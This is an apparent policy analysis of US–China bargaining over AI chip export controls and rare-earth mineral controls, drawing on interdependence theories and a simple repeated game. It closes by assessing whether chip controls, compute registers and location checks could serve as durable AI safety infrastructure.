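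A limit of 758 chips is small compared with the largest training clusters, which already had 100,000 H100s in 2024, but it still allows serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the H100's processing speed but slower connections. At the same efficiency, 758 chips could repeat that training in about five months. A company might also rent up to the limit from each of several unconnected operators, though it could not easily combine the chips for one large training run.

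The limit looks stranger beside the H200 decision, because Washington seems to have tightened the rental route while it was willing to let China buy so many chips outright. Together, the 879,000 H200s it had approved for China by May 2026 have nearly 1,160 times the processing performance at which a foreign data centre now needs a licence. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, because BIS reviews data-centre licences case by case and can approve them too.

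The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers.

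BIS also loosened some controls in the same document. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced. The repeal also removed a control on exporting certain AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

### Why Washington acted when it did

The White House released the rule the week after Huang resigned from Nvidia. He had admitted to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials believe the executive worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously. A Reuters article in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), described the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was acting, after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

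Observers who usually disagree attribute the rule to this cause. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said in a post on X reported by VOA that the Huang controversy had driven the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. Even BIS, the office that issued the rule, said in its press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

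The rivalry had already delayed the rule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent had pushed for tougher action for months, but the process was slowed by Trump's efforts to win over Xi and by advisers who doubted the value of commercial warfare. Bessent and other officials also wanted BIS to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump was asked about the dispute on the day he left for Asia and said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also warned that acting could cause a "blow-up with China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

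Presidents rarely give a foreign government's reaction as their reason for holding back an export control. But the rule faced other obstacles besides China. Lutnick's department controlled the decision, and Perfil reports that he favoured a softer version of the rule. Nvidia also had influence, and GZERO Media writes that an earlier US investigation of Megaspeed continued until Nvidia intervened.

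The rental gap is also older than the truce. BIS once advised that a company selling computing power was not exporting anything, and it later backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to control rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes both positions. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If BIS is right, it left its own rule unenforced for three years, starting well before mineral controls gave China much power over Washington. Concern for the truce can explain only the later part of the delay.

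### How Beijing responded

MOFCOM protested on 17 November that the rule departed from the presidents' consensus. It threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Two days later Xi received Trump warmly and said the two countries should manage their differences and prevent escalation. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its minerals ban on the United States into late January.

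The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Beijing blamed the rule on Trump's advisers and had good reason to protect its relationship with him. Restoring the rare earth controls would have ended the truce. China had also been restrained earlier in the year. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) records that MOFCOM protested in June 2026 at a US move to close "loopholes" in chip rules. MOFCOM punished ten American organisations later that month, but cited the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies rather than the chip rules.

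Beijing also loses little by waiting. Its suspensions of mineral export controls run out in January, weeks before the deadline for existing data centres to get their licences. MOFCOM can therefore decide about minerals before it is clear how many licences BIS will grant, and can offer restraint in return for generous approvals.

As of early December, the data-centre rule remains in force, and BIS is accepting public comments until about 18 January. China has taken no known countermeasure aimed specifically at the rule. It announced export licences for certain robots on 30 November, but it is unclear whether these were related to chips. Nvidia reinstated Huang, an opponent of strict chip controls, on 23 November with Trump's help. Trump has told Fox News that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

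The rule is the clearest evidence that Chinese pressure does not prevent new US controls. Washington acted even though China's suspended mineral measures were due for renewal within days. China may still have influenced the rule's contents. GZERO Media thinks the administration designed it to avoid antagonising Beijing too much. The case-by-case review and 90-day grace period are consistent with that, but they would also suit American chip companies and data-centre operators, so they are weak evidence of Chinese influence. The rule could also be something to trade, like the software limits of 2025, since Reuters notes that Trump often threatens China with technology measures before meetings.

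### Which cases support a causal claim?

The table ranks the cases by how likely it is that Washington would have acted differently without Chinese pressure.

| Rank | US decision | Best evidence that China caused it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025 | Both sides suspended measures for a year, then extended them to the same day | The same deal covered tariffs and farm goods |
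| 2 | Software limits lifted, July 2025 | Lutnick tied their removal to rare earth licences | Washington had probably imposed them as leverage |
| 3 | Data-centre rule and Megaspeed listing held back, 2026 | Trump gave China's reaction as a reason | Lutnick's department and Nvidia also resisted |
| 4 | H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Bessent and Lutnick linked the chip to the trade talks | Officials had earlier denied it, and Nvidia lobbied hard |
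| 5 | H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | It followed the Busan truce by six weeks | The government took 25%, and China discouraged purchases |

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ranks narrowly ahead of the second case. The evidence of an exchange is about equally good in both, but the rule closed a gap that enforcement officials cared about, so its suspension is better evidence of what pressure can achieve.

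The H20's release is weaker evidence that Chinese pressure changed US controls than the delays of 2026 are, largely because Trump later released the H200, a far more powerful chip, when China was pressing less hard. The terms were similar, with a larger payment. He would quite possibly have released the H20 even without a magnet shortage.

China's clearest successes were against measures that Washington had introduced only weeks before. None of the five cases shows China forcing the United States to repeal a major chip rule issued between 2022 and 2024. The H20 and H200 decisions weakened those rules in practice, but they are also the decisions that Nvidia's influence and the revenue best explain.

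### Controls withdrawn, delayed and never proposed

A withdrawn control is the easiest effect to study. BIS publishes a notice or writes to the companies, which tell their investors, so researchers can compare the dates with those of Chinese measures. Only the US motive for the withdrawal is in doubt. The software limits and the Affiliates Rule are examples, although the rule is only suspended.

Delay is harder to establish because it depends on when officials would otherwise have acted. Outsiders learn this mainly from government insiders, who have their own interests. Bessent's complaints about the Commerce Department are good evidence of a dispute over Megaspeed, but he was a party to it. While a delay lasts, it can matter as much as a withdrawal. Reuters estimates that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies between early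 2025, when BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and November 2026, when it did.

The third effect, controls that officials never proposed, is the hardest to observe because it leaves no draft or date. An official who expects the White House to reject a measure for the sake of the truce may not draft it. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or the official simply thought the measure was a bad idea. Leaks help little, because people tend to leak arguments they lost, not ideas they never raised. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that BIS had orders to avoid tough measures against China during the trade talks. That suggests the effect is real, but the report does not identify any controls that went unproposed as a result.

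Congress is a rough comparison for BIS because it does not negotiate with Beijing. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, ten months before BIS acted on the same problem. In April lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. An analyst quoted by CNA expects Beijing to treat it as a "pretty big red line". BIS has issued nothing similar during the truce. The truce explains some of that difference, but lawmakers are also freer to propose measures because they don't have to administer them.

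The next few months may provide better evidence. The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and take control in January, about when the truce expires. GZERO Media expects lawmakers to add chip controls to the annual defence bill before then. If the truce collapses and BIS quickly issues rules too detailed to have been drafted in a few weeks, officials had probably been holding them back. If it issues nothing, officials either had nothing ready or still hope for another deal.

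## Does mutual dependence restrain both sides or invite escalation?

In October 2025, China responded to a new American export rule with its largest set of mineral controls. In November 2026, it responded to another American export rule with a protest, and a week later it extended the pause in its minerals ban. The two economies depended heavily on each other both times, so dependence alone cannot explain why China escalated the first time and held back the second. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether mutual dependence leads to restraint or escalation.

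### What the theories predict

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways trade adds to a country's power. The "supply effect" is that a country can use trade to stock up on what it would need in a conflict. The "influence effect" is that it gains power over its partners because it could stop trading with them. This influence is greater if the partner gains a lot from the trade, would adjust slowly and painfully to losing it, and has powerful domestic groups that depend on it. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the supply effect in today's rare earth stockpiles and in efforts to become self-sufficient in chips.

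The difficulty of adjusting to a lost supply can matter more than the value of the trade. The United States spends very little on gallium imports, but the factories that use the metal cannot quickly find another large source. On Hirschman's account, both governments should use the influence that such dependence gives them while they have it, and try to reduce the other's. He gives little reason to expect restraint for its own sake.

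Dependence can also help two parties keep a bargain. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compares this to an exchange of hostages. A supplier that builds a factory to serve one customer loses much of its investment if the customer leaves, so it has a reason to keep the bargain. If the customer has made a similar investment, both have something to lose. Williamson argues that credible threats also come mainly from irreversible, specialised investments, but that threats are unilateral attempts to gain an advantage, while commitments are reciprocal and protect a relationship. A hostage restrains one side only if the other would really carry out its threat.

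The Busan truce resembles an exchange of hostages, because each government suspended rules that it can restore if the other misbehaves. But suspending a rule involves no investment, the rule is easy to restore, and neither suspension commits anyone beyond January 2027. Meanwhile, the United States and its allies are spending heavily on mineral refineries, and China on chip factories, so that each side can do without the other. In Williamson's terms, these projects are closer to threats than to commitments, since they would make a break easier to survive.

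*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). This argument challenges the common liberal view that economic networks spread power and make all members vulnerable to one another.

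To exploit its control of a hub, a government needs institutions that can use it. China's history fits this well. China was effectively the monopoly producer of rare earths by 2009, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but its 2010 stoppage against Japan was brief and informal. It began to restrict minerals systematically only after passing the Export Control Law in 2020. However, Farrell and Newman's detailed evidence comes from bank messaging and the internet. Their account of how hubs grow does not cover state policy or the underselling of foreign competitors, to which China owes much of its dominance in refining.

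They expect countries that have been targeted, or fear they will be, to leave the network, rebuild it or find a hub of their own with which to retaliate. Their early example is ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that Washington briefly cut off from American suppliers in 2018. That seems to have prompted Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chips, four years before the first large chip rule. On this theory, escalation and separation should reinforce each other, though slowly, because leaving an established network is expensive.

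In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic views. He argues that the risk of war depends on both leaders' current dependence on trade and how much trade they expect in future. He defines the second factor as "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment", as quoted by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians. Leaders who expect trade to continue want peace so that they can keep its benefits. If they expect to lose access to raw materials and markets, the same dependence makes them more willing to fight.

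Copeland's theory is about war, and his cases run from the Napoleonic Wars to the Cold War, so applying it to export licences stretches it somewhat. But it suggests that a control can do damage beyond the goods it blocks. In December 2024, BIS said it wanted to impair China's domestic chip industry. After that, Beijing had little reason to expect that good behaviour would restore its access to American technology.

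### A game about cutting the other side off

A small repeated game shows when the fear of retaliation is enough to restrain a government. The numbers are illustrative. Each year, a government can keep trading or cut the other side off. If it cuts the other side off, it gains 10 once. The other side then retaliates permanently, and the government loses 4 a year starting the next year. The discount factor is 0.9, so a loss next year counts 90% as much as the same loss today.

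If the government's dependence lasts, the threatened loss is:

4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.9³ + … = 4 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 36

Giving up 36 to gain 10 makes no sense, so the government keeps trading. Now suppose it is finding other suppliers, and its dependence falls by 40% a year. Each year's retaliation then does only 60% as much harm as it would have done the year before:

4 × (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 4.7

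Cutting the other side off is now the better choice. With these numbers, restraint fails once dependence falls by more than about 21% a year. The table shows other cases.

| What the government expects | Threatened loss | Does cutting off for a gain of 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Its dependence lasts | 36 | No |
| Its dependence lasts five more years, then ends | 14.7 | No |
| Its dependence lasts three more years, then ends | 9.8 | Yes, just |
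| Its dependence falls by 40% a year | 4.7 | Yes |
| Its dependence lasts, but there is a 75% chance that the other side will cut it off next year anyway | 9 | Yes |

The last row illustrates Copeland's argument with numbers. The government depends on the trade as much as in the first row, but restraint has only a one-in-four chance of preserving it, so restraint is worth a quarter as much.

Diversification can therefore weaken restraint. If the United States and its allies build enough refineries, China can do them less harm, so the United States risks less by tightening chip controls. Likewise, China risks less by banning mineral exports if it can make its own advanced chips and tools. But diversification also makes a country a less tempting target, because cutting off a customer who has other suppliers achieves little. The most dangerous period may be when one side has nearly finished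 replacing the other's goods and the other has barely begun.

In the game, each government also knows how dependent both sides are, whereas real governments have to guess. Japan keeps its mineral reserves secret, and Chinese planners have reasons to hide both the strengths and the weaknesses of their chip industry. Haste also makes mistakes more likely. The Carnegie Endowment noted that China's December 2024 reply was the first to come the day after an American move, and warned of miscalculation if the exchanges became more erratic.

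Treating each country as a single player also leaves out domestic politics. It is hard to describe the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick over chip exports as one government comparing 10 with 36. Companies such as Nvidia can make restraint more likely by lobbying for sales, while a scandal can make a new control hard to avoid, as one did in November 2026. Farrell and Newman expect a government's ability to resist this kind of coercion to depend partly on how independent it is from businesses that profit from the existing network.

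What each side gains from escalating also depends on third countries. American chip controls work only if the Netherlands and Japan cooperate, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, either side's success may depend on which instructions such countries follow. Chinese controls also hurt buyers in Japan and Europe, giving them reason to finance refineries that would also reduce China's leverage over the United States.

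The most important omission is probably that governments seldom choose between full trade and none. They can delay a licence or restrict a single element. If a measure a tenth as large brings a gain of 1, and the other side replies in proportion, the threatened loss is 3.6 and the measure is not worthwhile. But it is worthwhile if the other side does not respond to small measures. Retaliation can also be temporary. If it lasts only one year, even a complete cut-off brings a loss of only 3.6, against a gain of 10. A truce that quickly ends one round of retaliation may therefore reduce the expected loss from starting the next.

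### Will chip controls outlast mineral controls?

How long restraint lasts depends on how quickly each side can replace what the other supplies. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, asks which side's leverage would last longer if both used their chokepoints to the limit. He compares the two chokepoints on five criteria and finds the American one stronger on each.

| Camba's criterion | Chinese mineral controls | American chip controls |
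|---|---|---|
| Durability | Strongest at the start, because high prices soon attract new suppliers | Stop Chinese companies from learning by working with the best chips and tools |
| Replaceability | Western countries have ore and know how to refine it | US and allied companies control about 90% of chipmaking equipment |
| Precision | A ban also raises prices for China's own manufacturers | Performance thresholds pick out particular chips |
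| Feedback | Each use increases support for other sources | Chip sales pay for the next generation of chips |
| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs wear down China's advantage | Large technology companies and deep capital markets support the industry |

Camba's strongest argument is that China's refineries are easier to replace than the West's chipmaking equipment. A new refinery uses chemistry that Western companies developed decades ago, whereas a Chinese rival to ASML has to reproduce a machine that no other company has managed to sell. Smuggling doesn't make up for the restricted supply of chips either. He cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, or 6 to 10% of the country's AI computing capacity.

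Camba is less convincing on how long China's leverage will last. His main precedent is the 2010 dispute, after which Japan found new suppliers and built lasting capacity of its own. But after fifteen years of diversification, Japan was still buying hundreds of tonnes of Chinese yttrium in 2025, and it lost nearly all of that direct supply in 2026. Camba accepts that heavy rare earths will take longer to replace than light ones, and he expects the planned projects to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they come online at full capacity. That would still leave Beijing with several years of strong leverage.

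Licensing has, however, allowed China to choose its targets quite precisely, at least for direct sales. Yttrium exports required a licence, and yttrium prices soared in Europe but stayed low in China. China also sent more yttrium to other countries while it cut off Japan. Camba concludes that Chinese manufacturers bear much of the cost of a ban, because the price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in China rose by about 40% in August 2025. But China had not put neodymium or praseodymium under its rare earth licences.

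Camba argues that China's purchases of American chips finance the next generation and keep China dependent. Part of this feedback argument is weaker now that Beijing has discouraged purchases of the H200. Nvidia's profits have grown anyway, so American chips will keep improving without Chinese money, but China cannot become more dependent on them without buying them.

The chip controls also need political support to last. Camba writes that they depend on allied coordination and American leadership. He treats the H200 decision as a way to keep China tied to American hardware, but it also shows that a president can loosen a control long before China has found a substitute. The United States may therefore stop using the chokepoint while it still exists.

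### How far has China replaced American chips?

The CSIS paper by Harithas makes a more basic objection, that China may not need as many AI chips in total as the United States. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million and China about 4.6 million. That could still be enough if China concentrated its chips in a few places. The largest American training cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips, and Harithas thought China could match that and possibly keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

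Of the 4.6 million, about 2.7 million were Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million were Huawei's Ascend processors. Chinese-made chips would make up about 41% of the total by number, but less by computing power if Camba is right that the modified Nvidia chips are better than Chinese ones. The total includes projected deliveries of 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in 2024 and 2025. Washington blocked H20 sales for several months of 2025, so the real total may have been lower.

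On this account, chip controls may hold China back only moderately now but much more later, if training keeps growing as projected. Harithas cites expert estimates that one leading AI model could need millions of chips by 2030, compared with about 25,000 for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. China could not meet that need with smuggled chips, old stock and limited domestic production. Mineral controls, by contrast, have their greatest effect before the new refineries open.

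China's progress in manufacturing equipment is uneven. In 2022 SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines by using multi-patterning, which splits a fine circuit pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. Every extra step takes time and adds a chance of error. Harithas also reports an allegation that Huawei has a prototype EUV machine, which fires lasers at droplets of tin as ASML's do, and was aiming for volume production in 2027. A prototype is still far from a machine that can run day and night in a factory.

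Design software may be harder to replace. Huawei could build its own phone system on open-source software after American restrictions cut off its access to Android in 2019, but chip-design tools have no comparable open-source base and depend on decades of experience with real factories. Harithas therefore expects China to look for ways around the hardware problem as well, such as training one model across several data centres or finding methods that need fewer calculations.

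High-bandwidth memory is another obstacle because it is scarce worldwide and the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment says Chinese companies have made progress in memory chips generally, but that does not show they can make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

Harithas's figures end with 2025, and Camba wrote in the first days of 2026, so neither covers China's 2026 output of AI chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines. Indirect evidence from 2026 suggests that China is not yet self-sufficient. Chinese AI companies were using billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which they would hardly have needed if domestic chips were plentiful and good enough. An analyst expected Beijing to treat a proposed American law on chipmaking equipment as a red line, which makes sense only if Chinese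 factories still need foreign machines.

Beijing may be resisting the H200 because it is confident in Huawei's chips. It may equally be willing to accept a shortage of computing power for several years to give Huawei a protected market. Either way, Beijing now values access to American chips less, so the promise of more of them is a weaker reason for restraint.

### The record since 2023

The two governments have mostly alternated between escalation and restraint, in rounds lasting weeks or months. The spring 2025 round lasted 69 days, from the American tariff of 2 April to the London agreement on 10 June. The autumn round lasted 31 days, from the Affiliates Rule to the Busan summit. RSIS recorded that China's rare earth exports fell and recovered along with the spring round.

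Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, describes this as "managed interdependence". He contrasts it with the embargo of 1973, when Arab oil producers cut off countries that supported Israel. China and the United States try to control how exposed they are to each other without breaking off trade, and Beijing does this through licences it can delay or speed up. "Managed interdependence" fits the record since 2023 better than steady restraint or a spiral of escalation, but it does not explain when a round will start or stop.

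The game helps explain why the rounds stopped. Both sides faced large losses from a long break and drew back before those losses had accumulated. The game is less helpful in explaining why the rounds began. If retaliation was so damaging and predictable, the game implies that Washington would not have issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, after seeing what happened to magnet supplies that spring. Perhaps officials misjudged China's reply, or expected a summit to end the retaliation soon. The second possibility would fit the version of the game in which retaliation lasts a single year.

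China has tightened more than it has eased. It put seven more rare earths under licence in the spring round and has kept them there. After the autumn round it suspended its new rules but did not repeal them. The United States, by contrast, announced in December 2025 that it would let China buy a more powerful chip than it had allowed at the start of the year, and its next major tightening came only in November 2026. Farrell and Newman's theory explains the growth of China's controls well, since a government that has built institutions to run such controls has little reason to dismantle them, but it does not explain why Washington loosened its chip controls.

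The best evidence of restraint comes from November 2026. In January, Xing and Hu of RSIS thought Beijing might answer tighter American chip controls with stricter mineral controls. As of early December it has not done so, despite the data-centre rule and the threat of a new 20% tariff. Their argument that Beijing fears losing its customers for good if it goes too far has held up better. China's June ban on exports to ten American organisations fits both ideas, because it was a clear response but affected little trade.

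Copeland's theory is hard to test on these events because outsiders cannot observe what leaders expect. Trade relations were deteriorating in November 2026, which should have pushed Beijing towards a harder line. But a summit had just taken place, and the truce had been extended twice in one autumn, so Chinese leaders may still have expected trade to continue. The suspensions that end in January 2027 offer a better test. If Beijing lets its controls return while Chinese factories still need foreign machines, a loss of faith in future trade will explain the decision much better than falling dependence.

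## Can chip controls under this pressure serve as stable safety infrastructure?

How stable chip controls need to be depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. A government can suspend a reporting rule during a trade dispute and restore it a few months later with little lasting harm, but it cannot safely suspend a limit on training for that long, because a few months are enough to train a new model.

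### What safety would require

If alignment is fairly easy, careful testing and ordinary engineering will make most powerful systems behave as intended. The main dangers would then be accidents, careless developers and people who use AI to attack others. Governments would want to know who controls large amounts of compute, hear quickly about serious incidents and keep known criminals from renting chips. They could do much of this with customer checks, data-centre records and incident reports. Each country could run its own system, and one missed report would rarely cause a catastrophe.

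If alignment is hard, tests may not reveal that a system is dangerous until someone has built it. Governments might then have to stop everyone from training systems above a certain size until researchers know how to make them safe, which could take years. The limit would have to bind both American and Chinese developers, since neither would stop for long while the other continued. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the two countries cap the number of calculations in a training run, and track chips and their use to check that members comply.

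Even a short gap in such a limit could defeat it. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, running at an assumed 40% of maximum speed, would get there in about a month:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The Busan truce initially suspended several measures for a year, which would be enough time for about a dozen such training runs. Restoring the rule afterwards would not reverse the effects, because people can copy a trained model, and chips bought during the gap stay in use for years.

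Small yearly risks also add up. A training limit with a 90% chance of surviving each year's negotiations would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 98% a year, the chance would be 82%.

Nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, so a government might reasonably keep chip registers, location checks and trained inspectors ready, and set a strict training limit only if the evidence called for one. Performance thresholds could then change from year to year, as they do now, as long as negotiators left the registers and inspectors alone.

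### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on chip controls for safety has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety uses need rules that outlast trade disputes.
2. The United States and China trade chip rules in those disputes.
3. Therefore, nobody can rely on chip rules for safety.

Training limits need lasting rules much more than incident reports do. A defender of chip controls could add that safety also needs some flexibility, because thresholds go out of date as chips improve, and officials should be able to relax a limit when tests show that a type of model is safe. This is a good reply if officials relax rules because of test results, but in July 2025 two cabinet members linked the release of the H20 to magnets.

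The two governments do trade some chip rules. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in a clear exchange, but the major chip rules of 2022 to 2024 have stayed in force. The best reply to the concern about trading is that Congress could stop negotiators from trading away some controls. The Commerce Department can now allow or block exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would give lawmakers a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules.

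The same bill would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report from early December 2026. If it became law that month, the ban would last until at least June 2028, well beyond the end of the trade truce in January. That would be far more stable than a suspension renewed two months at a time, but still short for a training limit that might have to last a decade.

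Congress also bargains, though mostly with the White House and American companies. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded lawmakers to drop an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence package. This year's bills may pass in another deal. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, expects "policy concessions" in which President Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers gain control over chips. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), he puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65%. A law made this way would still be harder for Chinese negotiators to undo than a BIS notice.

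Some chip rules have been used as bargaining material, but that does not make every part of the control system unreliable. A rule that came out of a bargain can also be reliable. Arms-control treaties are bargains, and some have lasted for decades because both sides continued to value them, but a safety rule tied to a deal about soybeans and tariffs is much less likely to last.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as an asset to restrict or bargain with. It proposes layered controls instead: thresholds on training compute, limits on who may use powerful models and at what scale, and checks on who accesses them through the cloud. A developer would find it harder to get around all three than any one of them.

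Layers work best when they fail independently. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance of failing, all three would fail together only 2.7% of the time. But one president could weaken all three in a single trade deal, and the extra layers would then add little protection, though they work better against smuggling.

A narrower version of the sceptical argument is sound. A training limit that exists only as an American export rule cannot be relied on for years if a president may relax it in trade talks. Chinese pressure could prolong that risk. Triolo claims that China's rare earth licensing will constrain American action against China for a decade. He is writing about trade and security policy, but it is reasonable to infer that the same pressure would weaken AI safety measures that target Chinese developers. The inference does not extend to rules on American developers.

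### Which parts would last?

The table breaks the chip-control system into its main parts and also includes oversight of American developers, which does not depend on export controls. The last two columns are inferences from how the two governments have behaved since 2023, and no source in the field the table covers has tested them.

| Part | Chinese lever | Has Washington bargained over it with Beijing? | After a trade deal | After a rupture |
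|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of advanced chips to China | Mineral licences; discouraging purchases | Yes, though Nvidia's lobbying also mattered | Probably weaker | Probably stricter, while China builds its own chips |
| Licensing and customer checks | Mineral licences; refusing to arrange visits in China | Yes, over the Affiliates Rule | Survive with gaps | Survive elsewhere; visits in China probably stop |
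| Data-centre reporting | Threats of countermeasures | The truce partly explains delays; no known trade | Survives, perhaps with generous licences | Survives outside China |
| Chip location checks | Refusing the chips; security and antitrust cases | No known case | Survive elsewhere; China may ask for an exemption | Survive elsewhere; few new chips reach China |
| Concentrated production | Yttrium and other mineral licences; a domestic chip industry | Not directly | Survives, but erodes slowly | Survives at first, with shortages and faster Chinese replacement |
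| Oversight of US developers | None directly | No | Survives | Survives in law, with more pressure to race |

Denying chips to China is the least useful part of chip controls for AI safety overall, because it limits only one country's developers. It is also likely to be strictest when relations are worst, which is when an agreement covering both countries would be hardest to reach.

Data-centre records would be more useful if they covered what customers do with the chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access mainly concerns who the customers are. Morrison Foerster notes that it also applies when an operator who already owns the chips starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Exporters must also report shipments to the American-owned recipients that the rule exempts in five countries. Officials could use this information to learn where many chips are and who rents them, but not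 whether someone is training a dangerous model.

In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting that kind of information. American developers would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and on the safety tests they had carried out. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. There is no sign that Chinese pressure played any part in this.

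Concentrated production is probably the most durable part, because negotiators cannot quickly trade away ASML's technical lead. As long as a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, governments can require new safeguards there. China can threaten that production by restricting yttrium and other materials, although no such restriction is known to have reduced AI chip output. It can also build factories that no American or allied government supervises. The proposed Match Act is meant to slow this by pressing allies to stop selling China certain chipmaking tools. Under the final text, according to Eastland, American officials would first negotiate with those allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly.

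Oversight of American developers does not require China's consent. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and they have since accepted deadlines for implementing it. By 31 December 2026 each is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report citing Reuters. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, and an independent committee of its board is to review compliance.

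These commitments would suit a world where alignment is fairly easy, provided the companies keep them. If alignment is hard, a binding American limit could still cover a lot, because American companies would hold about three-quarters of the two countries' AI chips by number, on CSIS projections for the end of 2025. But China would be free to continue, and American officials would face pressure at home because of that. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China has no direct leverage over American developers, but fear of China may do more than such leverage could to prevent a strict limit on them.

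### The H20 summons and location checks

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had announced 17 days earlier that it would resume selling the chip in China. In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, or hidden ways for outsiders to access and control them. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had one.

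Members of Congress had indeed made such calls, introducing the Chip Security Act that May to stop smugglers from moving advanced chips to China. Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise doubts about the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Huawei's processors. The summons is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials feared a back door, but much better evidence that an American tracking requirement gives them a public reason to refuse American chips.

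A location check need not give anyone control of a chip. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away:

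300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A chip that responds quickly enough to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying its secret key. A chip that doesn't respond at all may have been smuggled, unplugged or broken, so officials still have to go and look.

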